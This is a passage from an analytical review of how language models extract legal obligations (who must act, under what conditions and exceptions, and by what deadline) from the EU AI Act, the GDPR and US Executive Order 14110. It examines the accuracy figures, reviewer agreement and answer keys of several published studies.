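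The reviewing standard was also lenient on implicit assignees. Where the model had used background knowledge, the experts only had to find its answer reasonable within the legal framework. Two different parties could both be reasonable answers even where the law assigns the duty to only one. The experts also judged values that were already filled in, so a record that named the provider but omitted a deployer who shares the duty may well have passed.

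The paper does not count missed obligations, and sentences that the pipeline wrongly lets through also cause problems. The experts accepted the second module's classification for only 83% of the GDPR sentences. When the second module lets through a sentence that imposes no duty, the third module still tries to identify an assignee.

### The AI Act study, and what 729 counts

In *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026) applied the same pipeline and model to the AI Act alone, with a better review of the results. Four doctoral students judged 60 sentences, with two students judging each one, and a fifth expert then reviewed all 60 and resolved the disagreements. Assignee accuracy was again above 0.99, and the source labels were right 97% of the time.

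One statistic in the paper looks alarming. Krippendorff's alpha for the assignee, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, is −0.01, and Galli and colleagues interpret negative values as systematic disagreement among the experts. For the assignee this is very likely a misreading. Alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each judge 60 records, and the only "wrong" verdicts are one on each of two different records. They disagree on 2 of 60, so $D_o = 0.0333$. Only 2 of the 120 verdicts are "wrong", so two verdicts picked at random would differ about as rarely, and $D_e = 0.0331$. Alpha comes out at −0.01, although the reviewers agreed on 97% of the records. When nearly every answer is correct, alpha drops to around zero whatever the reviewers do. The GDPR, where the lawyers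 really did disagree, was not part of this second study.

The abstract gives the number of obligations as "603 out of 729 total", which could suggest that the AI Act contains 729 obligations. It doesn't. The ICAIL paper breaks the same 729 down by category, and they are candidate sentences, meaning sentences that contained one of the keywords. The model classed 603 of them as obligations and 31 as prohibitions. The other 95 were constitutive statements, entitlements and the like. (The ICAIL paper's totals for the other two laws appear to be swapped. Its categories add up to 499 for the DSA and 423 for the GDPR, and it prints the reverse.)

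The 634 sentences that went on to the third module produced 862 records, or about 1.4 per sentence, since one sentence can impose several duties. The counts by assignee are counts of these records, so the abstract mixes two units when it states that 136 of the 603 obligations bind the European Commission. This makes the Commission's share look like 23%. The paper's table lists the Commission 146 times, which is about 17% of the 862 records. The count for providers also differs between the table (93) and the text (85). These discrepancies don't affect the accuracy figures, but someone might quote the counts to show whom the AI Act burdens most.

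The counts in the table also depend heavily on how names are merged. The table lists 35 obligations for market surveillance authorities, 26 for notifying authorities and 31 for the national competent authority, a term defined as either of the two. An official who filtered for "market surveillance authority" would see 35 rows and could miss up to 31 more. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, has 36 entries, and a separate row called "Office", presumably the same body, has 8.

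Of the 862 records, 108 require something to be in a certain state, and in most of those the assignee has to be inferred. At that rate, a sample of 35 AI Act records would contain four or five such requirements, so the ICAIL paper's near-perfect score on the AI Act is probably based on very few of the cases where the assignee is hardest to identify.

### Provider or deployer?

Both Bologna papers use Article 14(3) of the AI Act as an example of such a requirement. It provides that human oversight measures "shall be commensurate with the risks", and the researchers infer that the duty falls on the deployer, as the party most logically associated with those measures. They make this inference themselves when setting out the legal framework, and it is not an output of Llama.

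The text of the Act supports a different answer. The same sentence goes on to list two kinds of oversight measure. Before selling the system, the provider builds in the first kind and identifies the second kind for the deployer to implement. Under either option, the provider works out what oversight the system needs.

Article 16(a) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that their systems comply with the requirements in Section 2, which includes Article 14. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They are otherwise free to organise their own resources for carrying out the measures the provider has indicated.

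In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the division the same way. They say the provider is responsible for the system's design and the deployer for organising oversight. They think this split is poor because automation bias, the human tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, occurs on the deployer's premises, while only the provider has a duty to make overseers aware of it. Their criticism depends on Article 14 not binding the deployer.

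A good extraction would therefore record two separate duties. The provider must make the oversight measures commensurate with the risks, under Article 14(3) read with Article 16(a), and the deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, under Article 26(2). A list that assigned the first duty to the deployer could lead a provider to omit measures it must settle before the product goes on sale. Such a list can still be corrected before Article 16 applies, which will be in December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (those in Annex III of the Act) and in August 2028 for those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

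The pipeline would have had trouble finding this answer because it gives the model only the article itself and the provisions that the article cites. Article 14(3) does not cite Article 16. Article 16 refers to Article 14 only indirectly, by citing "Section 2", which contains it. To find this link, the software would need an index of incoming references and a record of which articles each section contains. Neither is hard to build from the structured text that the EU publishes.

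A strong model might still name the provider, either from the rest of Article 14(3) or because it saw the AI Act in training. But recall from training works only for famous laws, and an answer that relies on it should be labelled "background knowledge". Dal Pont and colleagues concluded that references beyond the nearby paragraphs mattered less than the surrounding text. That may be true on average, but their samples contained only a handful of requirements on things, so a case like Article 16(a) would barely affect the average.

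### No test of implicit assignees alone

No published test of models from 2025 or 2026 seems to score sentences with an implicit assignee separately from sentences that name one, or passive sentences separately from active ones. The Bologna scores pool all of these. Galli and colleagues expect larger proprietary models to do at least as well as Llama, which is plausible, but they did not test any.

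Other recent studies don't directly measure how reliably models identify who must act. Koniaris and colleagues did not ask their models for the actor. *DOCKET* uses gpt-5-mini to fill in an actor for its 676,000 provisions but publishes no score for that field. *Who Gets Heeded?* comes closest. The obligations that its parser missed and GPT-5 recovered were typically in the passive voice or inside definitions. This is evidence that grammar-based methods easily miss passives, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 then named the right party. In the "EPA may publish" errors described earlier, GPT-5 got both the actor and the type of rule wrong.

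Older work measured accuracy on the actor field directly, using weaker models. *GerPS-Compare* (2024) tested several methods on German legal norms. XLM-R, a small multilingual model that labels words, reached an F1 of 0.77 at finding the main actor and 0.62 at finding a "contributor", a separate label for other parties involved. LeoLM, a German language model, scored at most 0.42 on the main actor. Systems that label words can only mark words in the text, so even a perfect one would leave the field empty for "the informed consent shall be dated and documented", which doesn't name who must act.

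A first version of the missing test would take little work. Dal Pont and colleagues have published their validation results, which should include a source label for each assignee. Someone could score the "stated" assignees separately from those that the model took from context, citations or background knowledge. But the second group would be small, since there are only 104 records, and the labels are sometimes wrong. A proper test would need a few hundred sentences that lawyers had chosen because they don't name the assignee. The lawyers would also have to agree on the answers first, and lawyers often disagreed on the GDPR.

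## Capturing conditions, exceptions and cross-references

A record can name the right party and action and still be wrong, because most duties bind only some parties some of the time. A threshold, an exemption or a reference to another article often determines who is bound. If the extraction omits one of these, the record still looks complete and matches a real sentence of the law, so a quick check against the source will probably not catch the error. Models have also misread exceptions in US states' unemployment insurance laws.

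### The GDPR's record-keeping duty

Article 30(1) of the GDPR requires each controller to keep a record of its processing activities, and Article 30(2) puts a similar duty on processors. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from both duties, unless their processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, is not occasional, or includes special categories of data under Article 9(1) or data on criminal convictions and offences under Article 10.

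Let $N$ be the number of employees. Let $R$ mean that the processing is likely to create a risk, $O$ that it is occasional, and $S$ that it includes special-category or criminal data. Then

$$\text{duty applies} \iff N \ge 250 \;\lor\; R \;\lor\; \lnot O \;\lor\; S$$

Any one of the four is enough. The table compares the correct reading with two faulty records. The first omits the exception, and the second records only its first half, "does not apply below 250 employees".

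| Organisation | Correct answer | Exception left out | Half the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer with 400 staff | must keep a record | must | must |
| Dental practice with 40 staff (health data) | must | must | **exempt (wrong)** |
| Shop with 12 staff and a monthly payroll | must | must | **exempt (wrong)** |
| Volunteer group that once took names for a street party | exempt | **must (wrong)** | exempt |

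Capturing only part of the exception does more damage than leaving it out. The exemption helps very few organisations, because almost any employer runs a payroll, which is hard to call occasional. Omitting it therefore creates unnecessary work for only a few, whereas recording only the 250-employee threshold would lead most small businesses to believe they are free of a duty they have.

Software can lose the exception even if it classifies every sentence correctly. Paragraph 5 contains "shall not" but prohibits nothing, so a good classifier will discard it as imposing no duty. The exception then survives only if the model is also given paragraph 5 when it fills in the record for paragraph 1. To allow for this, Dal Pont and colleagues supply the whole article. They treat an exception as a negative pre-condition, a fact that must be absent for the obligation to apply.

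The model also has to follow cross-references. Article 9(1) lists the special categories of data that paragraph 5 mentions. They include religious beliefs, so a German employer that deducts church tax from wages holds special-category data. Dal Pont and colleagues' software fetches cited provisions only from the same regulation, so it does not resolve conditions that depend on another law.

Some exceptions are not mentioned in the provisions they limit. Article 2(2)(c) excludes purely personal or household activity from the GDPR, and Article 23 lets EU or national law restrict several duties, including the Article 12 duty to tell someone that an answer will be late. Article 12 mentions neither. Dal Pont and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't model every exception as a pre-condition of a particular obligation. STARA, a system for surveying whole legal codes, has a step that adds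 context to each provision.

### A change that affects only the exception

In late November 2026 the European Parliament adopted Omnibus IV, a simplification package separate from the Digital Omnibus. It raises the exemption's threshold from 250 to 1,000 employees and keeps the duty for high-risk processing, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises* (2026). The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) adds that the package will come into force only after the Council formally adopts it. As of 27 November the Council had not done so, and the 250-employee rule still applied. Once the package is in force, the record's exception will need rewriting, but its assignee and action will stay the same.

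An earlier position taken by the European Parliament's committees shows how much can depend on one connecting word. The Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the extension of certain mitigating measures* summarises that position as exempting organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff from record-keeping "unless and to the extent that" a specific processing activity (i) is likely to result in a high risk, (ii) constitutes a core activity. The summary doesn't show whether "and" or "or" joins the two conditions. For a company with 600 staff that sends out other firms' newsletters, handling addresses is a core activity but probably not a high-risk one. The company would have to keep a record of that activity if the word is "or", but not if it is "and". Anyone updating a list of obligations should wait for the published regulation and copy its connectives exactly.

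Dal Pont and colleagues left logical connectives ("and", "or", "if-then") out of their scheme because these are hard to extract. A record in their format can list all the right conditions without showing whether a party must meet one or all of them.

### The low GDPR scores in the Bologna study

In the Bologna study, Llama 3.3 70B did worst on the two fields that hold this material, the pre-conditions and the specifications (standards, methods and time limits). As with the assignee, any disagreement between the two experts counted against the model, and the number of disagreements can be calculated from the published rates.

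| | AI Act (35 records) | DSA (38) | GDPR (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conditions, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Experts disagreed (derived) | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Both rejected the entry (derived) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Specifications, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Experts disagreed (derived) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Both rejected the entry (derived) | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The score for GDPR pre-conditions was only 0.45 mainly because the two experts often disagreed, and each split verdict counted as an error by the model. Of the 31 entries, both experts accepted 14, both rejected one, and they split on 16. A third expert ruling on the split entries could have put the score anywhere between 0.45 and 0.97. The published confidence interval, 0.29 to 0.62, accounts for the small sample but not for this disagreement.

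The experts agreed on 15 of the 31 entries, which is no better than chance. For a single pair of experts reviewing every entry, Cohen's kappa would be about −0.25 if they split the 16 disputed rejections evenly, and about 0.05 if one expert made them all. The score is therefore very weak evidence of how well Llama captures conditions in the GDPR. The DSA figures are better evidence of real mistakes, since both experts rejected three pre-conditions and four specifications there.

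Dal Pont and colleagues blame the disagreement partly on their own definitions, which they consider too broad to apply consistently. For the record-keeping duty in Article 30(1), one competent lawyer might accept an empty pre-condition field because the sentence states no condition, while another might insist on the whole of paragraph 5. Both would have a reasonable case unless the definitions specified how far from the sentence a reviewer should look.

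### ANNOTARES: which words state the condition

People agree much more when the question is narrower. In *ANNOTARES*, Schwarz and Strötgen (2026) had six people label each word and punctuation mark in German statutory sentences as part of the *Tatbestand* (the legal condition), part of the *Rechtsfolge* (the legal consequence), or neither. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89. The data set has 539 sentences, made up of all 439 in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act and samples of 50 each from the laws on student aid and building.

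The labels follow German legal theory and don't match obligation records exactly. In "An administrative offence may be punished by a fine", the first three words are the condition, although the sentence contains no "if". The party who must act can also count as part of the condition, so "The controller must inform the data subject" is read as "If someone is a controller, they must inform the data subject". Consequences include permissions as well as duties, so the scores measure how well a model separates conditions from consequences, not whether it recognises an obligation.

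Schwarz and Strötgen compared small models trained on 351 of the data-protection sentences with two Claude models that had only instructions and examples. They chose Claude Opus 4.6 as their frontier model in February 2026, and the other was Haiku 4.5, which is cheaper. (One passage of the paper names the much older Claude 3 models, but the appendix gives the exact version of Haiku.) The test set was 45 sentences from the same Act.

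| Model | Token accuracy | Macro-F1 | Conditions with exact boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, trained | 0.854 | 0.798 | 0.579 |
| BERT-LER, trained | 0.842 | 0.782 | 0.595 |
| mBERT, trained without grammar labels | 0.757 | 0.679 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first prompt | 0.820 | 0.735 | 0.581 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, first prompt | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.395 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second prompt | 0.678 | 0.619 | 0.186 |
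| Claude Haiku 4.5, second prompt | 0.703 | 0.606 | 0.209 |

The best trained model leads on token accuracy and macro-F1, but Opus with the first prompt does equally well at finding exactly where a condition starts and ends, which is closer to what an obligation record needs. The published shares imply that the test contained about 43 conditions and that Opus matched 25 of them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's share runs from 0.43 to 0.72, so the test can't separate the top models. All of them got the boundaries wrong in about four conditions out of ten, though this measure counts a misplaced comma as much as a lost "unless".

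The second prompt did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it, adding grammatical labels for every word, and Schwarz and Strötgen suggest the extra complexity got in the way. The prompt also contradicts itself. One rule labels the actor as a condition in sentences of the form "the controller has to do X", but one worked example labels "The controller has to cooperate with the Federal Commissioner" as neither condition nor consequence. A model that followed the example would discard plain duties, which fits the results for Opus, which found seven of the eight "neither" passages with this prompt but only 8 of the 43 conditions. A prompt written by a model needs careful proofreading before being run over a whole statute.

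The trained mBERT did about as well on the student-aid and building laws as on the data-protection law. That is encouraging, but the samples from those laws were chosen to resemble the training text in length and word frequency, and the Claude models were not tested on them.

The scheme has only three labels and none for exceptions, so "if" clauses and "unless" clauses both count as conditions. Section 6(4) of the Act, for example, makes it unlawful to dismiss a data protection officer "unless" there are facts that justify dismissal without notice. A model could get a perfect score without identifying that an "unless" clause stops the rule from applying.

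### De Jure: extracting, judging and repairing

In *De Jure*, Guliani, Gill and colleagues (2026) tried to improve records without human labels, using a pipeline built at the investment company Vanguard that runs in a loop.

1. Software splits the law into sections, and a model turns each section into records with separate fields for conditions, constraints (such as time limits), exceptions and penalties.
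2. A second model, Cohere's Compass, scores the output from 0 to 5 on 19 criteria. Six concern the section's title, dates and citations, five its definitions, and eight each rule.
3. If the average for one of these groups is below 90%, the first model gets the scores and written criticisms and tries again, up to three times.
4. The pipeline keeps whichever version scored highest.

The loop processes the definitions before the rules so that the rules build on corrected terms. But the model receives only one section at a time. It copies a citation into the record, and no later step fetches the cited text, so the model cannot capture an exemption in another section.

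The four extraction models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. On US rules for investment advisers, they averaged between 4.74 and 4.85 out of 5, and between 4.53 and 4.75 on the criteria for individual rules. They scored lowest on completeness, at 4.06 to 4.27.

Compass assigned these scores, and no person checked them against the law. Using a separate judge is better than having a model score its own output, but a record still gets a high score if both models misread an "unless" in the same way.

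The judge's instructions are also lenient about missing conditions and constraints, which they describe as "minor issues" for completeness. To pass, a rule's eight scores must total at least 36 out of 40. A rule could score 3 for both completeness and fidelity to the source, which the scoring guide describes as "notable gaps or minor inaccuracies", and still pass with 5s on everything else.

Guliani and colleagues use the same judge scores to pick the best draft and to report the result. If the drafts were all equally good and the scores varied only at random, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of three would still score about $0.85\sigma$ above the average. Keeping the top-scoring draft guarantees that the score never falls, but the record itself could get worse. In their test with Llama on HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, allowing three attempts instead of one raised the score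 for definitions from 3.16 to 4.42, which is probably too large an increase to be noise alone. The score for rules, which contain the conditions and exceptions, rose only from 4.49 to 4.65.

The repair they showcase, of a record for section 164.306 of the HIPAA rules, has the same weakness. The section lets health organisations choose their security measures but requires them to consider certain factors. The first draft of the record scored 55%. The model then expanded the summary and changed the rule type from "clarification" to "definition-application", and the record passed with exactly 36 points, including full marks for completeness and accuracy.

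The repaired record still lists the organisation's size, its technical infrastructure and the cost of the measures as *conditions*, but they are factors to weigh, and the duty to weigh them applies whatever they turn out to be. The record also omits the regulation's fourth factor, the probability and criticality of the risks. The input printed in the paper lists only the first three, so the fourth may have been lost before either model received the section. A judge given the same shortened text could not detect the omission.

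Overall scores fall as the laws get less regular, from about 4.84 on the investment rules to 4.76 on HIPAA and 4.71 on the AI Act. Guliani and colleagues argue from this that the judge's scores distinguish good work from bad, but most of the fall comes from titles, dates and definitions. On the rules themselves, GPT-5-mini scored 4.75, 4.75 and 4.71 across the three laws, and Qwen scored 4.64, 4.66 and 4.65. Either these models decompose all three laws equally well, or the judge is not very sensitive to mistakes in conditions and exceptions.

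Better evidence comes from using the records to answer questions. A model wrote 100 questions about HIPAA, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them twice, once from De Jure's rules and once from rules that an earlier pipeline had extracted. A model judge preferred the De Jure answers 74% of the time when each answer drew on one retrieved rule, and 84% when it drew on ten. This suggests that more detailed records are more useful than flatter ones, but the comparison doesn't measure how many exceptions De Jure missed. The model that wrote the questions was told to ask only what the passage could answer, so its questions wouldn't test exceptions elsewhere in the law.

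A simple way to test how well the judge, Compass, detects missing exceptions would be to delete the exceptions from a sample of records that lawyers had confirmed as correct, then have Compass score the records again. Guliani and colleagues report no such test.

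## Deadlines and task lists in executive orders

When extracting a deadline for an obligation record, it is easy to find a phrase like "within 180 days" but harder to work out what the 180 days run from. This problem comes up more in executive orders than in most legal texts because they contain long task lists. The most studied example is Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 requirements in the order, 108 of them with a deadline.

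President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but newer orders are drafted the same way. A December 2025 order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force on AI litigation (Federal Register, 2025). The order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, gives "the Secretary" 120 days for one task and 240 for another (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). A model given only the paragraph containing those two deadlines can copy them but can't identify which Secretary must meet them.

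### Kinds of deadline

A fixed deadline is a calendar date. A relative deadline counts from a trigger date, usually the date of the order. A recurring deadline repeats, and a chained deadline counts from the completion of some other task, so nobody can compute it until that task is done. These examples come from the official text of Order 14110 on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site:

| Kind | Task | Due date |
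|---|---|---|
| Relative | Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, within 150 days of the order (4.3(a)(ii)) | 28 March 2024 |
| Recurring | Assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, within 90 days and at least annually after that (4.3(a)(i)) | 28 January 2024, then at least yearly |
| Chained | Agencies' security review of their data, within 180 days of the development of certain guidelines (4.7(b)) | unknown until the guidelines exist |
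| Later of two dates | Copyright recommendations, 270 days after the order or 180 days after the Copyright Office publishes a study (5.2(c)(iii)) | 26 July 2024 or later |
| None | Considering changes to the rules on federal purchasing (4.5(d)) | none |

The order contains few calendar dates. One of them, "by 2025" in section 5.2(b), is a target for training 500 researchers, not a deadline. The Energy Secretary had 120 days to set up the training programme.

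A model also has to attach the deadline to the right verb. Section 8(c)(i) gave the Transportation Secretary 30 days to direct a council to assess the need for guidance on AI, but it set no deadline for the assessment itself. Section 7.1(a)(ii) required the Attorney General to direct an official to convene a meeting within 90 days, and that deadline applied to the meeting.

Some tasks include other tasks with their own deadlines. Paragraph 5.2(a)(i) of the order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot programme of shared computing resources, and gave other agencies 45 days to report what they could contribute. A record that keeps one deadline per paragraph would lose the 45-day deadline and the agencies it applies to.

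### The chain in section 4.5

Section 4.5, on AI-generated content, links three tasks:

- (a) Within 240 days of the order, the Commerce Secretary must submit a report on ways of authenticating, labelling and detecting such content.
- (b) Within 180 days of submitting that report, the Commerce Secretary must develop guidance on the existing tools and practices.
- (c) Within 180 days of "the development of the guidance", the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, must issue guidance to agencies on labelling and authenticating their own content.

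The documents in (b) and (c) are separate and assigned to different agencies, and OMB's deadline runs from the Commerce guidance. A quick reader could mistake (c) for the publication of the guidance in (b).

Let $d_0$ be 30 October 2023, $t_a$ the day Commerce submits its report and $t_b$ the day it finishes its guidance. The deadlines are

$$D_a = d_0 + 240 \qquad D_b = t_a + 180 \qquad D_c = t_b + 180$$

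If everyone finishes on the last permitted day, these deadlines fall on 26 June 2024, 23 December 2024 and 21 June 2025, the last of which is 600 days after the order. Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker marks the last two as "Tbc" and gives those dates as the latest possible. A model that counted every period from the date of the order would put (b) and (c) on 27 April 2024, two months before the report they depend on was due.

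A "latest possible" date holds only if the earlier deadlines it depends on are met. Under Section 4.4(b), the White House science office had until 27 April 2024, a Saturday, to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund biology research then had 180 days to make their grantees follow it. The agencies' latest possible date was therefore 24 October. According to the tracker, the science office released the framework on Monday 29 April, and the tracker lists 26 October as the agencies' deadline. The shift is only two days here, but a report that was six months late would delay every deadline counted from it by six months.

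The trigger may also be hard to observe. Commerce had to submit its report to two officials but wasn't told to publish it. Guidance could also count as "developed" when a draft exists or only when it is final. An outsider who reads the text perfectly may therefore still be unable to fill in the date. The best entry for (c) is a rule ("180 days after 4.5(b) is complete") with the estimated date next to it.

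When the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, OMB's task was not yet due. A list that still showed "OMB, labelling guidance, 21 June 2025" that spring had the right assignee, action and date calculation, but the duty no longer existed. The latest possible deadline for agencies' security review of their data was 22 January 2025, two days after the rescission. Stanford's tracker still contains both rows, with a notice at the top that the order has been rescinded, so anyone who copied the rows without the notice would list cancelled deadlines as current.

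### MITRE's test of 2024

An early test of language models on a full task list also used this order. *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents* (Kramer, Leavens and Scarlat, 2024) compared four systems with people. The three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The idea came from an earlier job in which several colleagues had spent tens of hours searching the order and a companion memo.

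The researchers tested the leading systems of April 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Cohere's Command R+, which used retrieval-augmented generation. They uploaded the order, about 20,000 words long, as a PDF to each system's ordinary chat window. They gave each system six listing tasks, each in a new chat, and ran each task once without refining the prompts.

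Three MITRE employees with experience in health policy did the first three tasks. They could search the web but not use AI. All of them used the full four hours allowed, while the systems took minutes.

To build the answer key, the researchers analysed the order separately and settled their differences. They also rechecked the key wherever the AI systems agreed on a different answer. These are the F1 scores as published:

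| Task: list all... | Humans | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Command R+ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| federal organisations mentioned | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| actions assigned to the health department | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| actions due within six months | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| actions on fairness and bias | – | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| actions that apply to all agencies | – | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
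| new reports, guidance and similar documents | – | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

On the three tasks that people also did, Gemini and Claude averaged 0.82 and the humans 0.83. On deadlines, however, the humans did much better than Gemini.

The last two rows of the table are probably swapped. The printed key for the all-agencies task has eight items, so recall on it must be a multiple of one eighth. The published recall figures for the documents task (0.25, 0.50, 0.63 and 0.50) all fit this after rounding, but those for the all-agencies task do not (GPT-4's is 0.07). The swap would also fit Kramer and colleagues' report that three systems wrongly added many items to the all-agencies list. Those errors should lower precision, yet Claude's published precision on that task is 0.93. If the rows are swapped, the best score on duties that bind every agency was 0.53.

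### How the systems got the deadlines wrong

The key for the six-month task has 58 actions, so the published precision and recall can be turned back into approximate counts.

| | Items listed | Correct | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average) | about 42 | about 42 | about 16 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47 | 40 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Command R+ | 73 | 48 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
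| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 23 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 14 | 4 | 54 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Command R+ had a lower F1 score than Claude and the human analysts, but it missed the fewest deadlines. Someone who must not miss a deadline might prefer its list, despite its 25 wrong rows. The analysts made no incorrect entries but missed about a quarter of the actions after four hours of work.

One of the three kinds of error Kramer and colleagues describe is stopping before the end of the document, which GPT-4 seemed to do. On the all-agencies task, all its answers came from section 4, although the key also has items from sections 2, 6, 7 and 10. Limited space may have been part of the problem. The researchers estimated GPT-4's working memory at 32,000 tokens (word pieces), and 20,000 English words usually come to about 27,000 tokens, which leaves little room for anything else. GPT-4 was the only system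 whose training had included information about the order, yet it did worst. Gemini's six-month list was short but nearly all correct, which looks like another case of stopping early, though the researchers don't diagnose it.

Command R+ listed actions due after the six months were up. The paper doesn't explain why, but eight of the order's provisions, including 4.5(b) and 4.5(c), set a deadline "within 180 days" of something other than the order itself. A system that matched the phrase without checking when the 180 days begin would wrongly list all eight.

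On the all-agencies task, Command R+, Claude and Gemini included tasks from section 10 that belong to OMB. OMB had to write guidance for all agencies, and the systems treated what that guidance would require as duties the agencies already had. For example, section 10.1(b) requires OMB's guidance to tell each agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days of the guidance being issued, so agencies had no deadline for the appointment until OMB issued it.

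The key has errors too. It omits section 10.1(h), which gave the General Services Administration 180 days to make it easier for agencies to buy AI tools. A system that correctly listed that task would have lost precision, so the analysts' perfect precision implies that none of them listed it. The key also has the Health Secretary producing a strategic plan within 90 days. The order allows 90 days to set up a task force, which has a year from its creation to write the plan. MITRE's own key for the health department task has the correct deadlines. For a request for information on privacy rules (9(a)(iii)), the key lists two officials whom OMB only had to consult and omits OMB, which was assigned the task.

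The health department key is similarly broad, since two of its nine items are tasks for the science office and the Commerce Department, which had to consult the Health Secretary. Gemini's perfect score means it listed both. A strict reader who left out only those two would have had a recall of 0.78, the same as Claude, Command R+ and the humans, though those three may have missed other items.

These faults are too small to change the ranking on deadlines. The bigger limitation is that the scores count the actions found but don't separately measure whether each system gave the right number of days.

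None of the four systems is close to the current state of the art, and a 2026 model would very likely do much better. Giving a model one clause at a time, as in the GPT-5 test on the EU AI Act, would also keep it from stopping halfway through the document, but Kramer and colleagues did not try this. That method would make chained deadlines harder to handle, because a model given only 4.5(c) can't calculate when 4.5(b) is due.

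### Agreement between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question. To measure the effect, Kramer and colleagues gave three of the systems 100 multiple-choice questions about the order, five times each. They left out Claude because it had drafted the questions. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would score about 20%.

| | Average correct | Range over five runs | Correct by majority vote |
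|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.4% | 62–86% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4 | 38.4% | 22–55% | 41.0% |
| Command R+ | 37.6% | 36–40% | 40.0% |

Voting barely helped, and it made Gemini worse, possibly because its weaker runs outvoted its best one. But agreement between runs was a good guide to which of Gemini's answers to trust. Its answers were correct 92.9% of the time when all five runs agreed, 67% when four agreed, and 20.6% when three or fewer agreed, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern.

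For Command R+, agreement between runs gave almost no indication that an answer was correct. Its runs agreed with one another about as often as Gemini's, but when all five agreed, the answer was correct only 42.6% of the time. This is probably because its search step picks the same passages each time. If the right passage isn't among them, the model makes the same mistake in every run.

These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers ran each listing task only once, so applying them to task lists is partly guesswork. An item that appears in only one of five lists deserves a check, but comparing the lists cannot reveal an item that all five omit, however well the runs agree. Merging the lists would help if the runs missed deadlines independently. If each run found 69% of the deadlines, as Claude did, all five would miss the same one only 0.3% of the time ($0.31^5$),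 which is less than one of the 58 deadlines. At Gemini's 40%, they would still miss about 8% ($0.6^5$), or between four and five deadlines. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, however. A system that tends to stop early will omit deadlines near the end of the document in most runs, so the merged list will probably omit them too.

### How people build the same lists

Human-made lists of the order's requirements differ in how many they include. Stanford HAI counted 150. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, put the number at "over 100" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). MITRE's key has 58 tasks due within the first 180 days, while Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) gives 21 deadlines in the first 90 days and 48 in the next 90, a total of 69.

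Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams divided the text. Section 4.2(a) required the Commerce Secretary to make AI developers report on their models and owners of large computing clusters report on their clusters. MITRE counts this as one action and Stanford as two. In section 5.1(b), on visas, Stanford gives each thing the Secretary of State had to "consider" its own row, while MITRE again counts one action. But Stanford sometimes combines tasks. Its row for 4.4(b)(iv) covers both a framework for stress-testing DNA screening, due within 180 days of an earlier step, and an annual report on the results. The row's deadline applies only to the framework, so someone who filtered the tracker for recurring reports would miss the annual report.

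The tracker's method comes from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), in which Lawrence, Cui and Ho reviewed two earlier executive orders and a statute on AI line by line. They searched for instructions such as "shall publish" and "shall consider" and sorted the 45 requirements they found into three types. A time-boxed requirement has a specified date, an open-ended one asks for a specific action but sets no date, and an ongoing one has neither a date nor a concrete deliverable. These types separate requirements that can become overdue from those that can't. By Stanford's count, 42 of the 150 requirements in Order 14110 had no deadline.

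Lawrence and colleagues found it hardest to determine whom the requirements bound. One of the earlier orders required certain agencies to publish plans for regulating AI, and left the heads of a White House committee to decide which ones. The researchers asked a member of the committee for the list, got no answer, and settled on 41 agencies themselves. A model could not have extracted the correct list from the order, because the order doesn't contain it. For another requirement, to publish an inventory of AI uses, the researchers started from a federal directory and removed the exempt agencies, which left 220. One row in a task list can therefore represent 220 obligations.

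GAO had a different purpose and produced a very different list. It reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB documents, and found 94 AI requirements as of July 2025. It included only current requirements that applied across the government or had "government-wide implications". This excludes duties that affect only one department, but includes the General Services Administration's duty to run an AI centre of excellence, because the centre serves every agency. Careful auditors could disagree about cases in between. Order 14110 is excluded because it was no longer in force.

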